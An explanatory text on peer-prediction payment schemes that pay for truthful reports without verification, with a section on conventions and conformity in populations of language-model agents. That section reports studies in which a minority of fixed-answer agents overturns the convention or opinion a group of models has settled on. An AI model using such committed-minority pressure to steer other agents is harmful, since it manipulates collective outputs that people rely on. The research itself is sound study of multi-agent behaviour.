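In all these models, a player sees one of a few possible signals and could report exactly what she sees. Someone grading an essay as pass or fail has a much finer impression of it than those two grades can express, so she has to choose a cutoff. Frongillo and colleagues studied what happens to that cutoff.

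In their example, each grader's impression is the essay's quality plus her own error. Quality and error follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread. Suppose a teacher sets the pass mark at 0.1, just above average, and pays graders for agreeing. A grader whose impression is 0.11 ought to pass the essay. But on average, half of an impression's distance from zero is the grader's own error, so her best guess of a colleague's impression is only 0.055. She puts the chance that he will pass the essay at about 48%, so she fails it.

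At first, only graders with borderline essays have this temptation. Once they give in, the working pass mark rises, perhaps to 0.13. Graders with essays just above 0.13 then have the same temptation, so the mark might rise to 0.16 next. It keeps rising until everybody fails everything. A pass mark slightly below zero instead falls until everybody passes everything.

A pass mark of exactly zero is an equilibrium, since a grader with an impression of 0.11 then thinks there is a 52% chance that her colleague will pass the essay too. But it is unstable, because the smallest error in either direction starts the drift. The two constant answers are stable. The basin of the informative equilibrium is therefore a single point, whereas honesty in the running example had a small basin.

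Frongillo and colleagues found an exception that explains the difference. If the essays fall into two well-separated groups, good and bad, and graders make only small errors, a pass mark between the groups can be stable under the plain matching reward because there are few borderline essays to start a drift. A signal that can only be 0 or 1, as in the running example, is an extreme case.

Deducting pay for matches across different essays reverses the result for the bell curve. As more graders fail essays, the deduction for answering "fail" grows, which pushes the pass mark back down. This makes zero stable and the constant answers unstable. But wherever the teacher sets the pass mark, it ends up at zero and half the class fails. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for a finer grade than she needs. With three grades, and errors somewhat smaller than in the first example, the boundaries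 settle at about −0.5 and 0.5, and she can decide afterwards which one to use as the pass mark.

### Conventions among language models

Language models can also adjust to one another over repeated play if their prompts include a record of earlier rounds. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, set up groups of 24 copies of the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen copies each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its last five interactions, but its prompt did not mention the wider group.

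The experiments used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, all from 2023 and 2024. Every group eventually agreed on a single letter, in most cases within about 15 rounds. No letter is truer than another, and agreeing on any of them earns the same reward, so neither truth nor payoff dominance can explain which one a group chose. The game therefore isolates the effect of the learning process.

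With only two letters to choose from, Q and M, copies with an empty memory showed no significant preference. Yet in 40 runs each, groups of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 chose M every time, Llama 2 chose it 36 times and Claude 26 times. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in Llama 3.1 to how copies responded to two mismatches. After one match, a copy nearly always repeated its letter, and after one mismatch it nearly always switched, whichever letter it had chosen. But after two mismatches, a copy that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this are enough to tilt the whole group, and asking one copy for its favourite letter would not reveal them.

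Next, they let a group settle on one letter, then added copies that always gave the other letter. The table shows how many of these committed copies it took to make the rest switch.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 | 11 |

A single committed copy out of 48 could turn a Llama 3 group from Q to M, and Llama 3.1 groups left Q without any committed copies. Going from M to Q was harder for every model except Claude, and for Llama 2 it took committed copies making up two thirds of the group. These figures are rough because each comes from ten runs or, for Llama 3, only three, but they are consistent with M having a larger basin than Q in most of these models, much as the constant answer has a larger basin than honesty in the running example.

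Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce the ending they had read about. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that models shown the prompt interpreted the game as having a single opponent and recommended sticking with the first letter that matched. In a group, this strategy would prevent a consensus because different pairs start with different letters. Llama 3.1 also abandoned an established convention, which a model following a script should not do. The reply answers the objection about a memorised ending well. It can't rule out that training contributes to the preference for M, but a group with that preference would reach the same outcome whatever its source.

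Larger groups are more predictable. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes. A few lucky early matches could decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averaged out in large ones, and above a certain size every group that reached a consensus chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 to roughly 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For some word pairs, a consensus on the losing word was unstable. For others, a consensus on either word was stable, but a large group that began with empty memories always started in the winning word's basin of attraction.

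Groups sometimes settled on a different word from the one individual copies preferred. Given "straight" and "gay", single copies of Llama leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". Flint and colleagues also found that groups converged on "her" for two models and on "his" for two others, although single copies of all four models had nearly the same slight preferences.

Models may not even need a reward to fall in with a majority. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed models a list of what every other member of a group supported and asked which of two opinions they wanted to support. There were no points and no memory of earlier rounds. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion nearly always followed one formula:

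*P* = ½ [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

Here *m* is the share of the group holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, so it runs from −1 to 1. *β* measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and *h* measures how much it favours the first opinion. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. A group can get stuck on the opinion its members don't favour if *β* is greater than 1 and *h* is small enough, which means below about 0.27 when *β* is 2. At that *β*, if *h* is 0.2, a group that starts out united behind the disfavoured opinion stays there, with about 94% of members holding it at any time. If *h* is 0.3, the group moves to the opinion its members favour.

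For Gemma 3, an open model from Google, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck. The figure was about 60% for a small Gemini 2.5 model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. Most of the pairs were political opinions, and the models answered with little or no reasoning, so these percentages may not apply to factual questions that a model can work out for itself. Gemma groups always came to favor renewable energy over fossil fuels, even when nearly all members started out favoring fossil fuels.

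The starting split affected whether Gemma groups chose to classify people by gender self-identification or by biological sex. Groups that began evenly split moved to self-identification, but those that began with 90% for biological sex nearly always stayed there. De Marzo and colleagues then took a group of 50 that had settled on self-identification and added 35 members who always favored biological sex. The group switched to biological sex and kept that view after the added members had left.

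## Making truth an equilibrium with a single question

Which equilibrium a population reaches depends partly on the payments, which whoever collects the answers can choose. In the 80/20 version of the running example, honesty is not an equilibrium under the plain matching reward, because a player who sees 0 does better by saying 1. Miller and colleagues adapted a method for paying forecasters so that honesty becomes an equilibrium with a single question, even though nobody checks the answer.

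### Paying for a forecast

Suppose a forecaster privately believes there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and she announces a probability *q*. One obvious scheme pays her *q* if it rains and 1 − *q* if it doesn't. She would then expect to earn 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which is largest when she announces that rain is certain (*q* = 1).

The Brier rule, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, uses squares instead. It pays 1 − 2(1 − *q*)² if it rains and 1 − 2*q*² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* expects to earn

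1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*) − 2(*q* − *p*)²

Her announcement affects only the last term, which is zero if *q* equals *p* and lowers her expected score otherwise. If her belief is 70%, her expected score is 0.58 for announcing 70%, 0.50 for 50%, and 0.40 for 100%. The Brier rule is called strictly proper because no other forecast gives her as high an expected score as her actual belief. Miller and colleagues describe two other strictly proper rules, the logarithmic and the spherical. They see no clear reason to prefer one of the three, except that the logarithmic rule is a poor choice when some events are very unlikely, since its penalties have no limit.

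### Treating a report as a forecast

A weather forecaster's pay can wait for the weather. Miller and colleagues replaced the weather with another player's report, in three steps:

1. Each player reports a signal.
2. The collector, who knows the prior and the accuracy of the signals, calculates how likely someone with that signal would think each possible report from her peer.
3. He scores this forecast against what the peer actually reported, and pays her the score.

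In the 80/20 example, a player who sees 1 should expect an honest peer to say 1 with probability 71%, and a player who sees 0 should expect it with probability 54%. The Brier rule then gives the following payments.

| Her report | Forecast that her peer says 1 | Pay if he says 1 | Pay if he says 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| 0 | 54% | 0.57 | 0.43 |

A player who sees 0 still thinks her peer will probably say 1. But if she reports 0, the collector enters a forecast of 54%, which matches her belief, and her expected reward is 0.503. If she reports 1, he enters a forecast of 71%, which she thinks is too high, and her expected reward is 0.441. Lying lowers her expected reward by twice the squared distance between the two forecasts, about 0.062, and the loss is the same for a player who sees 1. So truth-telling is an equilibrium again.

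The buyer with a bad experience in Miller and colleagues' own example faces the same signal probabilities. Under the logarithmic rule they used, she expects a score of −0.69 if she admits the bad experience and −0.75 if she hides it. She doesn't have to calculate this herself, as long as she trusts the collector to do it properly and expects the next buyer to be honest.

Honesty remains the best reply if the collector adds a constant to every payment or multiplies them all by a positive number. Miller and colleagues use this to pay for effort. In the running example, a player with an honest peer earns 0.559 on average if she looks at her signal and 0.537 if she says 1 without looking, a difference of only 0.022. If she values the effort of looking at 10 cents, the collector has to make each unit of pay worth about $4.60. If he also raises the payments so that nobody can end up owing money,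 he pays about $2.60 per answer. He could recover some of this by charging an entry fee.

The other equilibria are still there. This table gives the first player's average pay.

| First player's strategy | Second player reports his signal | Second player always says 1 | Second player always says 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the signal | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Always say 1 | 0.54 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
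| Always say 0 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Each player's best response to an honest player is now to be honest too, but if both always say 1, that still gives them about 50% more reward than honesty does. Always saying 0 is also an equilibrium, though a worse one for the players.

No scoring rule can fix this if each player's pay depends on only one peer. With two positively correlated signals, truth is a strict equilibrium only if a player earns more by matching his peer than by not matching, whichever answer the peer gives. Honest players sometimes fail to match, so they would earn more if they all always gave whichever answer pays more for a match. *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* gives an example in which people who always leave negative feedback earn $2.62 each and people who always leave positive feedback earn $1.54, both more than honest people earn.

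### All the equilibria of a yes-or-no question

Kong and colleagues worked out every equilibrium of this mechanism for signals that can only be 0 or 1. They use a break-even point, the probability of the peer saying 1 at which both reports have the same expected reward. Under the Brier rule, this point is halfway between the two forecasts, or 62% in the running example. A player there says 1 if she thinks her peer is more than 62% likely to say 1, and 0 if she thinks he is less likely. She is willing to choose at random only if her estimate is exactly 62%.

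Kong and colleagues prove that there are always between seven and nine equilibria, and that in each one everyone uses the same strategy. The running example has seven.

| What everyone does | Average pay |
|---|---|
| Always say 1 | 0.83 |
| Report a 1 honestly, but turn 19% of 0s into 1s | 0.59 |
| Report the signal | 0.56 |
| Turn every 0 into a 1, and 53% of 1s into 0s | 0.54 |
| Say 1 62% of the time, whatever the signal | 0.52 |
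| Report a 0 honestly, but turn 12% of 1s into 0s | 0.51 |
| Always say 0 | 0.43 |

So even an equilibrium in which people mostly tell the truth, but sometimes hide the less common signal, pays more than complete honesty. Swapping the two answers is not an equilibrium. If everyone swapped, a player who saw 0 would expect her peer to say 1 only 46% of the time, which is below the break-even point, so she would go back to saying 0.

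### Making truth pay most

Kong and colleagues then change the payments in two stages. They first choose the scoring rule that gives truth the largest possible lead over every equilibrium except the two constant ones, while keeping all payments between 0 and 1. Under this rule, two players in the running example who both say 0 get 1 each, two who both say 1 get about 0.59 each, and two who disagree get nothing.

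This is an agreement reward that gives less for matching on the more common answer. A player who sees 0 expects to match 46% of the time if she says 0, and that match is worth 1, so she expects to earn 0.46. If she says 1, she expects to match 54% of the time, but that match is worth 0.59, so she expects to earn 0.32. Players now earn 0.437 on average when everyone is honest, compared with 0.426 in the two equilibria that mix honesty with a little lying.

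The constant answers still pay more, since players who always say 0 get the full payment of 1. The second stage therefore adds a fine, which a player pays whenever all the other players give the same report. Her own report can't affect whether she pays it, so the fine gives her no new reason to lie and the equilibria stay the same. But players who have settled on a constant answer pay it every time, while honest players in a large group rarely do.

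With 16 players, a player's 15 honest peers all see the same signal only about 1.3% of the time. Kong and colleagues' formula sets the fine at about 0.67. Honest players then earn 0.428, players who always say 0 earn 0.33, and players who always say 1 lose 0.07. The equilibria with a little lying earn at most 0.426, so telling the truth earns more than any other equilibrium. For this example, 16 is the smallest group the proof covers. The method can't work with two players, because "all the others" is one person and the fine applies every time. Kong and colleagues also worked through a harder case, where the chance of seeing 1 could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, and found that they needed at most 30 players.

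The result rests on several assumptions about the signals and about what the collector knows:

- The collector knows the prior. If he wrongly thinks the two states are equally likely, he will turn reports of 1 and 0 into forecasts of 62.5% and 37.5%, with a break-even point of 50%. A player who sees 0 expects her peer to say 1 with probability 54%, so she lies. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings, or asking players for their own beliefs before they see the product.
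- The prior is symmetric, meaning that a given signal tells every player the same thing about every other player. If some graders are harsher than others, a single forecast for each signal will be wrong for some pairs, and the collector needs to know which kind of grader he is dealing with.
- There are only two signals. Miller and colleagues' payment makes truth an equilibrium with any number of signals, but the list of equilibria and the payments that put truth on top are for two.
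- The signals are positively correlated. If a player's signal told her nothing about her peer's, both reports would produce the same forecast and the same pay, and she would have no reason to prefer the honest one.
- One signal is more common than the other. In the 50/50 version of the running example, swapping the answers earns exactly what honesty earns, so truth can at best tie for first place.

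### Removing wrong equilibria instead

Kong and colleagues keep the constant answers as equilibria but give them low payments. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) instead removes these equilibria by comparing each report with those of several peers and using a computer search to find payments suited to the particular prior. According to Kong and colleagues, truth-telling is then, in most cases, the only equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy and nobody chooses at random.

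An example with four players and the 80/20 prior shows how this can work. Each player's report is compared with the other three. If exactly two of them agree with her, she gets 1 for a report of 1 and 1.5 for a report of 0. If all three agree with each other but not with her, she gets 0.1. Otherwise she gets nothing. If everyone always reports 1, nobody earns anything and a player who switches to 0 gains 0.1, so this isn't an equilibrium. Neither is everyone always reporting 0, for the same reason. Swapping the answers isn't an equilibrium either, but honesty is, and it pays 0.41.

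These payments change what a player gains by leaving a wrong equilibrium, whereas Kong and colleagues' fine does not. They can still fail when players use random strategies, a problem Jurca and Faltings left open. In the four-player example, suppose everyone ignores the signal and reports 1 with probability 0.61. Both reports then pay the same, so nobody gains by changing. Each player earns 0.44, which is more than they would earn by being honest, and the collector learns nothing. Jurca and Faltings also showed that there are always several equilibria when players can confer after seeing their signals.

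### Asking for predictions as well

Both approaches require the collector to know the prior, but collectors often don't. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, gets around this by asking each player for an answer and a prediction of what share of the others will give each answer. Prelec intended it for surveys about matters that only the respondent knows, and researchers have since applied it to language models.

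The serum rewards a prediction for being close to the actual shares. It rewards an answer for being "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted:

points for an answer = ln(share who gave it ÷ average prediction of that share)

The average is a geometric mean, and ln is the natural logarithm. An answer earns points if its share is above the average prediction and loses points if it is below, however popular the answer is.

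In the 80/20 example with a very large number of honest players, those who see 0 predict that 46% of people will say 0, and those who see 1 predict 29%. The average prediction therefore depends on the share of players who see 0, which depends on the true state.

| True state | Share who say 0 | Average prediction for 0 | Points for saying 0 | Points for saying 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 41% | 0.60 | −0.83 |
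| 1 | 25% | 32% | −0.26 | 0.12 |

A player who sees 0 thinks there is a 43% chance that the state is 0 and a 57% chance that it is 1. Saying 0 therefore earns her 0.11 points on average, while saying 1 loses her 0.29. A player who sees 1 expects to gain 0.05 by saying 1 and to lose 0.20 by saying 0. Both do best by answering honestly, even though the first player still believes most people will probably say 1.

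This works because people treat their own signal as evidence of what others have seen. Someone who sees 0 expects more 0s than someone who sees 1 does. She therefore expects the average prediction of 0s to be too low, because it includes predictions from people who saw 1.

The calculation assumes the shares are exactly 75% or 25%, depending on the state, which requires a large population. In a group of five, two people might see 0 in either state, and one player's answer changes the share by 20 percentage points. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* explains that players have to believe the collector can see the true distribution of signals. This strictly requires infinitely many players, though a modified version needs only a large number. A later variant, the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, works with small groups, but only for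 questions with two possible answers. Extending it to more answers requires a further assumption about how each player's signal affects her beliefs.

The serum still requires the players to share a common prior, and it restricts how their signals may be related. Waggoner and Chen (2013) proved in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Miller and colleagues make assumptions about what the collector knows, while Prelec makes them about the players' information.

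If everyone says 1 and predicts that everyone will, the answer is exactly as common as predicted and earns none of the serum's points for answers, while honest players in the example earn 0.07 on average. Prelec proved that no equilibrium gives players more of these answer points than truth-telling does, but others can give just as many. If predictions and answers are weighted equally, the two kinds of points always add up to zero across the whole group, so the group's total is the same in every equilibrium.

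### Why lying destroys information but relabelling doesn't

Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck wanted truthful reports to earn strictly more than the alternatives, even when the collector doesn't know the prior. They used information monotonicity, the principle that garbling data can't increase the information in it. If a player who sees 0 tosses a coin to decide whether to report it, her report becomes less informative about what her peer saw, and her peer can't make up for the loss by changing his own report.

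When everyone is honest, a player who sees 1 gives her peer a 71% chance of saying 1, and a player who sees 0 gives him a 54% chance, a gap of about 18 percentage points. If everyone who sees 0 instead says 1 half the time, the two predictions rise to 86% and 77%, and the gap halves to 9 points. If everyone always says 1, both predictions are 100% and the gap disappears. In general, the gap is multiplied by the difference between how often players say 1 after seeing 1 and how often they say it after seeing 0. Only honesty, where this difference is 1, and swapping the answers, where it is −1, keep the gap at full size.

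Kong and Schoenebeck built their Disagreement Mechanism on a more general measure of the same kind. The mechanism collects a signal and a prediction from each player, and works with any finite number of signals and with small groups. It pays each player for agreement, but pays the group for disagreement between people who report different signals. Players who collude know one another's strategies, so each can increase her own pay by agreeing more, but this reduces the disagreement that the group is paid for. Among equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy, truth-telling pays strictly more than any other except relabelling equilibria, which pay the same.

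No mechanism of this kind can do better, because the collector cannot tell whether players have swapped the labels. Suppose state 1 has a prior of 80% in one world and state 0 has a prior of 80% in another. Honest players in either world send the same reports and predictions as players in the other world who swap the labels throughout, so they receive the same pay. If honesty paid more than swapping in the first world, swapping would therefore pay more than honesty in the second. A collector who doesn't know which world it is can at best make the two pay the same. Kong and colleagues could break the tie only because their collector knows the prior.

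Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling unnatural and risky for the players because it requires extreme coordination. But this defence relies on truth being the more salient choice, and no longer on truth paying more.

### Is the highest pay enough?

Making truth the highest-paying equilibrium helps if the players can agree on an equilibrium before they see their signals. A group that compares the equilibria will then choose honesty, even if it pays only 0.428 against 0.426. But a group that can hold its members to a promise doesn't have to choose an equilibrium. In the 16-player example, suppose 14 players say 0 and two say 1, whatever their signals, and the players take turns being the two. No player faces unanimous peers, so nobody pays the fine, and the players earn 0.76 each on average. A player whose turn it is to say 1 would gain by saying 0 instead, so the agreement is not an equilibrium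 and Kong and colleagues' theorem doesn't exclude it. People who trust one another, or who can punish a defector, could still keep to it.

The fine has no effect on a population that learns by copying success. Everyone who faces the same peers pays the same fine, whatever they report, so which strategy earns more depends only on the underlying payments. With Kong and colleagues' payments, honesty spreads against players who always say 0 only if more than 88% of the population is honest, and against players who always say 1 only if more than 80% is. Under the Brier rule, the thresholds were 88% and 81%. Truth is now the highest-paying equilibrium instead of one of the middling ones, but its basin of attraction is almost the same size as before.

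Strangers who answer once, without conferring, can't bargain or learn from experience, so they have to work out that honesty pays most and believe that the others have worked it out too. Miller and colleagues expected few raters to be willing or able to check the mathematics, and suggested that outside experts or auditors vouch for the system. An honest player can also lose money on a particular question through bad luck and blame her honesty. In laboratory tests, people who knew only the payments were often less honest than people paid a flat fee.

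## Comparing agreement across many questions

Payments based on a single question need a collector who knows the prior, or players who also predict one another's answers. If the players answer several similar questions, the collector can measure how often they would match by chance and pay only for agreement beyond that, as in Feng and colleagues' proof about learning players. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) introduced this idea for yes-or-no questions. It focuses on crowd workers, who have no opinion until they do the work, so the payment has to make both the effort and an honest answer worthwhile.

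### Subtracting chance agreement

Suppose two players each answer the same three questions. The collector picks one at random as the bonus question, and each player gains 1 if their answers to it match. He then compares the first player's answer to one of the remaining questions with the second player's answer to the other, and each player loses 1 if those match. Neither player knows in advance how the collector will use each question.

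In the 50/50 version of the running example, the payments work out as follows.

| What the players do | Matches on the same question | Matches on different questions | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report the signal | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Both always say 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One reports the signal, the other always says 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both swap the answers | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| One reports the signal, the other swaps | 0.375 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

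Always saying 1 produces perfect agreement even between unrelated questions, so it earns nothing.

The deduction also fixes the 80/20 version, in which a plain matching reward leads a player who sees 0 to say 1. She expects an honest peer to say 0 on that question with probability 46%, but he says 0 on only 35% of questions overall. Reporting 0 therefore earns her about 0.11 on average, and reporting 1 loses her the same amount. Her best report is now the answer her peer is more likely than usual to give, even if he will probably give the other one.

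The collector doesn't have to know what is usual, because comparing different questions measures it. A payment based on one question and one peer has a fixed break-even point, which must lie between 54% and 71% if state 1 has the 80% prior, and between 29% and 46% if state 0 has it. These ranges don't overlap, so a collector who doesn't know which state is more likely can't choose a point that works for both. With the deduction, the break-even point is the peer's overall share of 1s, which is 65% in the first case and 35% in the second.

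### Three meanings of "truthful"

Honesty is an equilibrium under many payment rules that nobody would want to use, so researchers have defined three stronger guarantees. The first two definitions come from *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016), and the third comes from *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021).

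- A payment is *strongly truthful* if everyone earns strictly more when all are honest than under any other combination of strategies, except that a relabelling shared by all the players may tie.
- It is *informed truthful* if no combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and any combination in which somebody ignores the signal pays strictly less. Other strategies that use the signal may tie.
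- It is *dominantly truthful* if honesty is a best reply whatever the other players do, and is strictly better than ignoring the signal when the others are honest.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment is strongly truthful in the running example, since two honest people earn 0.125 each and can match that only by both swapping their answers. It isn't dominantly truthful, because someone whose peer swaps answers loses 0.125 by being honest and would gain 0.125 by swapping too.

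The last definition needs both parts because under a flat fee, honesty is a best reply to any strategy, but so is ticking the first box every time. The plain matching reward fails all three tests even with a 50/50 prior, because constant answers pay more than honest ones. The easiest example of a payment that is informed truthful but not strongly truthful has three possible answers.

### Correlated agreement

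Suppose half the photos in a collection show leopards, a quarter show apes and a quarter show monkeys. Two players always recognize leopards, but each identifies apes and monkeys correctly 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they report honestly, they match on 81.25% of photos and on 37.5% of pairs of different photos, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, the difference between these rates, gives them 0.4375. If they both label every ape and monkey "monkey", they match on every photo and on half the pairs of different photos, and they earn 0.5. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but both players earn more by merging the two labels.

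The problem is that a player who sees an ape should raise her estimate of the probability that her peer has seen a monkey, from 25% to 37.5%. Shnayder and colleagues call a set of questions *categorical* if seeing one answer always makes every other answer less likely for the peer. They proved that Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment is strongly truthful for categorical questions, and that it isn't for other questions if the correlations are the same for both players. Grades are rarely categorical, since a grader who thinks an essay deserves 2 out of 5 has reason to expect a colleague to give it 1 or 3. Among the 104 course questions that Shnayder's group also used in simulations, about a third of those with three grades were categorical, and none of those with four or five were.

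Their correlated agreement mechanism counts some different answers as matching. It has four steps:

1. For every pair of answers, the collector takes the probability that two players see that pair on the same question, and subtracts the probability that they would see it on two unrelated questions.
2. He makes a scoring table with a 1 wherever the result is positive and a 0 everywhere else.
3. He chooses a bonus question and two different comparison questions at random, as before.
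4. He looks up the two bonus answers in the scoring table, looks up the two comparison answers, and pays the first score minus the second.

In symbols, the first step calculates

Δᵢⱼ = *P*(*i*, *j*) − *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)

for a first player who sees *i* and a second who sees *j*. For the photos, this gives the following matrix, in percentage points.

| | Peer sees ape | Peer sees monkey | Peer sees leopard |
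|---|---|---|---|
| **Player sees ape** | +9.4 | +3.1 | −12.5 |
| **Player sees monkey** | +3.1 | +9.4 | −12.5 |
| **Player sees leopard** | −12.5 | −12.5 | +25 |

"Ape" and "monkey" therefore count as a match, and honest players now earn 0.5.

No strategy pays more on average than honest reporting. The average payment is the sum of the numbers in the matrix, each multiplied by the score for the reports that its two signals lead to. Scores can only be 0 or 1, so the largest possible sum counts every positive number and no negative one, and honest reports achieve this. If a player ignores her signal, all the numbers in a given column are multiplied by the same score. Each column adds up to zero, so her average payment is zero.

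However, calling every ape a monkey also earns 0.5. Correlated agreement is therefore not strongly truthful for these photos, though it is informed truthful. It gives a player a reason to look at the photo, but not to work out whether it shows an ape or a monkey.

Shnayder and colleagues proved that no other scoring table can solve this for a matrix like the one above, even if the collector knows every probability. To stop one player from swapping "ape" and "monkey", the table must, on average, give identical labels a higher score than mixed ones. But if both players use a single word for both animals, every mixed pair becomes an identical pair. This raises both bonuses and deductions, but bonuses rise more because ape–monkey pairs are more common on the same photo than on different photos, so for at least one choice of word, their total score increases. In the course data, correlated agreement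 could distinguish all the grades on roughly half the questions.

The collector only has to know which numbers in the matrix are positive, not how large they are, so players may differ in skill as long as the pattern of signs is the same for every pair. If he doesn't know the signs, he can estimate them from the reports. He splits the questions in half and uses the answers in each half to build the scoring table for the other, so that no answer affects the table used to score it. Players could still distort the table by lying, but they would not gain from it, because honest reports scored with the correct table already give the highest possible average.

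Estimation weakens the guarantee. With enough questions, there is a high probability that no strategy earns over ε more than honesty does, where ε is a small amount. Shnayder and colleagues' proof requires a number of questions that grows with the cube of the number of possible answers and with 1/ε², so halving ε requires four times as many questions.

### A payment that needs only four questions

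Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a payment that requires no knowledge of the correlations and no estimation. With yes-or-no questions, it works for two players who answer four questions each:

1. The collector divides the questions into two pairs.
2. A pair scores 0 if either player gave the same answer to both questions. Otherwise, each player said 1 once and 0 once, and the pair scores +1 if they agreed on both questions or −1 if they disagreed on both.
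3. Each player's pay is the score of the first pair multiplied by the score of the second.

The score in the second step is a determinant. The collector makes a two-by-two table that counts how often each combination of answers occurred, multiplies the two numbers on the diagonal, and subtracts the product of the other two. With *C* possible answers, the tables are *C* by *C* and the method needs at least 2*C* questions.

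A player who always says 1 scores 0 on each pair, so they earn nothing. In the 50/50 running example, honest players score 0.125 on average for each pair and earn 0.125 × 0.125, or 1/64.

A player's strategy multiplies the average score of each pair by a factor. This factor is how often she says 1 after seeing 1, minus how often she says 1 after seeing 0, and it also shrinks the gap between predictions when players hide some of their 0s. The pay is the product of two pairs' scores, so the factor is squared. Before squaring, it is 1 for honesty, −1 for swapping, and 0.5 for a player who turns half her 0s into 1s, so the squares are 1, 1 and 0.25.

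No factor can exceed 1, whatever a player's peer does, so honesty is always a best reply. If the peer swaps the answers, an honest player still earns 1/64 on average, but would lose 0.125 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment. If the peer ignores his signal, every strategy, including honesty, earns nothing.

Earlier payments with this property rewarded players for the mutual information between their reports, a measure of how much one report reveals about the other. Shannon's standard version uses logarithms of the probabilities, so no polynomial equals it. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) gives this as the reason it can't be estimated without bias from a fixed number of questions. With four questions, for example, the probability of any particular set of answers is a product of four probabilities, so the average of any payment based on those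 answers is a weighted sum of such products, which is a polynomial. The square of a two-by-two determinant is a polynomial in which each term multiplies four probabilities, so four questions are enough to estimate it without bias.

Unlike the scoring tables, the determinant can also separate apes from monkeys. If both players merge two labels, each table has an empty row, so its determinant is zero.

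But the incentives are weak. Honest players in the running example receive nothing about 93% of the time, gain 1 about 4% of the time, and lose 1 about 3% of the time. With six photos from the three-animal collection, their average pay is about 0.002. A collector can multiply the payments by a large number, but that also increases the gains and losses from luck.

### What the questions and players must be like

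Players don't have to share a prior or be equally skilled for Kong's result. There are still two important assumptions:

- The questions are similar and independent. Before looking, a player has the same expectations about each of them, and the answer to one reveals nothing about another.
- Each player uses the same strategy on every question.

The first assumption rules out a case where half the questions have an 80% prior for state 1, the other half have an 80% prior for state 0, and players can tell the two kinds apart at a glance. In this case, honest players earn 0.125 on average over many questions under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment. Players who always say 1 to the first kind and 0 to the second earn about 0.5 without looking at their signals. They use the kind of question as a shared cue, so they match on every question but on only about half the pairs of different questions.

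The second assumption can fail when players see all the questions before answering. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, gives the example of students who receive all their grading at once and adjust their marks to avoid failing everybody. He proved that honesty is still an equilibrium under Kong's payment. If the peers use one strategy throughout, a player who considers all the signals together can't do better than by reporting them honestly.

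The other guarantees fail, though. If both players ignore their signals and answer 1, 0, 1, 0, each pair of questions scores +1, so they always earn 1. Honest players earn only 1/4 on average, even if their signals are perfect and each answer is equally common, because both questions in a pair often have the same answer. In the running example, honest players earn 1/64.

Giving each player the questions in a different random order defeats this plan, because the two sequences then line up only by chance. Shnayder and colleagues proved that, under payments like theirs, players who receive shuffled questions gain nothing by changing strategy from one position to the next. Shuffling doesn't help if the players can coordinate on something visible in the questions.

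### What no payment can do

All of these payments either rely on an assumption about how the signals are related or let some relabelling earn as much as honesty. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, proved that this can't be avoided. They asked when a payment can be strictly truthful, meaning that a player whose peers are honest earns more by being honest than by doing anything else.

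Suppose Ann and Ben say whether they liked each of several films. They might have similar tastes and agree on 62.5% of the films, or opposite tastes and agree on 37.5%. If Ann alone swaps "liked" and "disliked" in her answers in either case, her reports and Ben's have exactly the pattern that honest reports have in the other case. A payment that favours honesty in one case therefore favours swapping in the other, just as when everyone swaps.

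The argument holds for any payment rule and any number of films. If relabelling one player's answers turns one world that the collector considers possible into another, no payment rule can be strictly truthful in both. Dasgupta and Ghosh avoid the problem by assuming that the players' signals are positively correlated. Kong allows both worlds, and her payment rule gives Ann as much for being the only player to swap her answers as for being honest.

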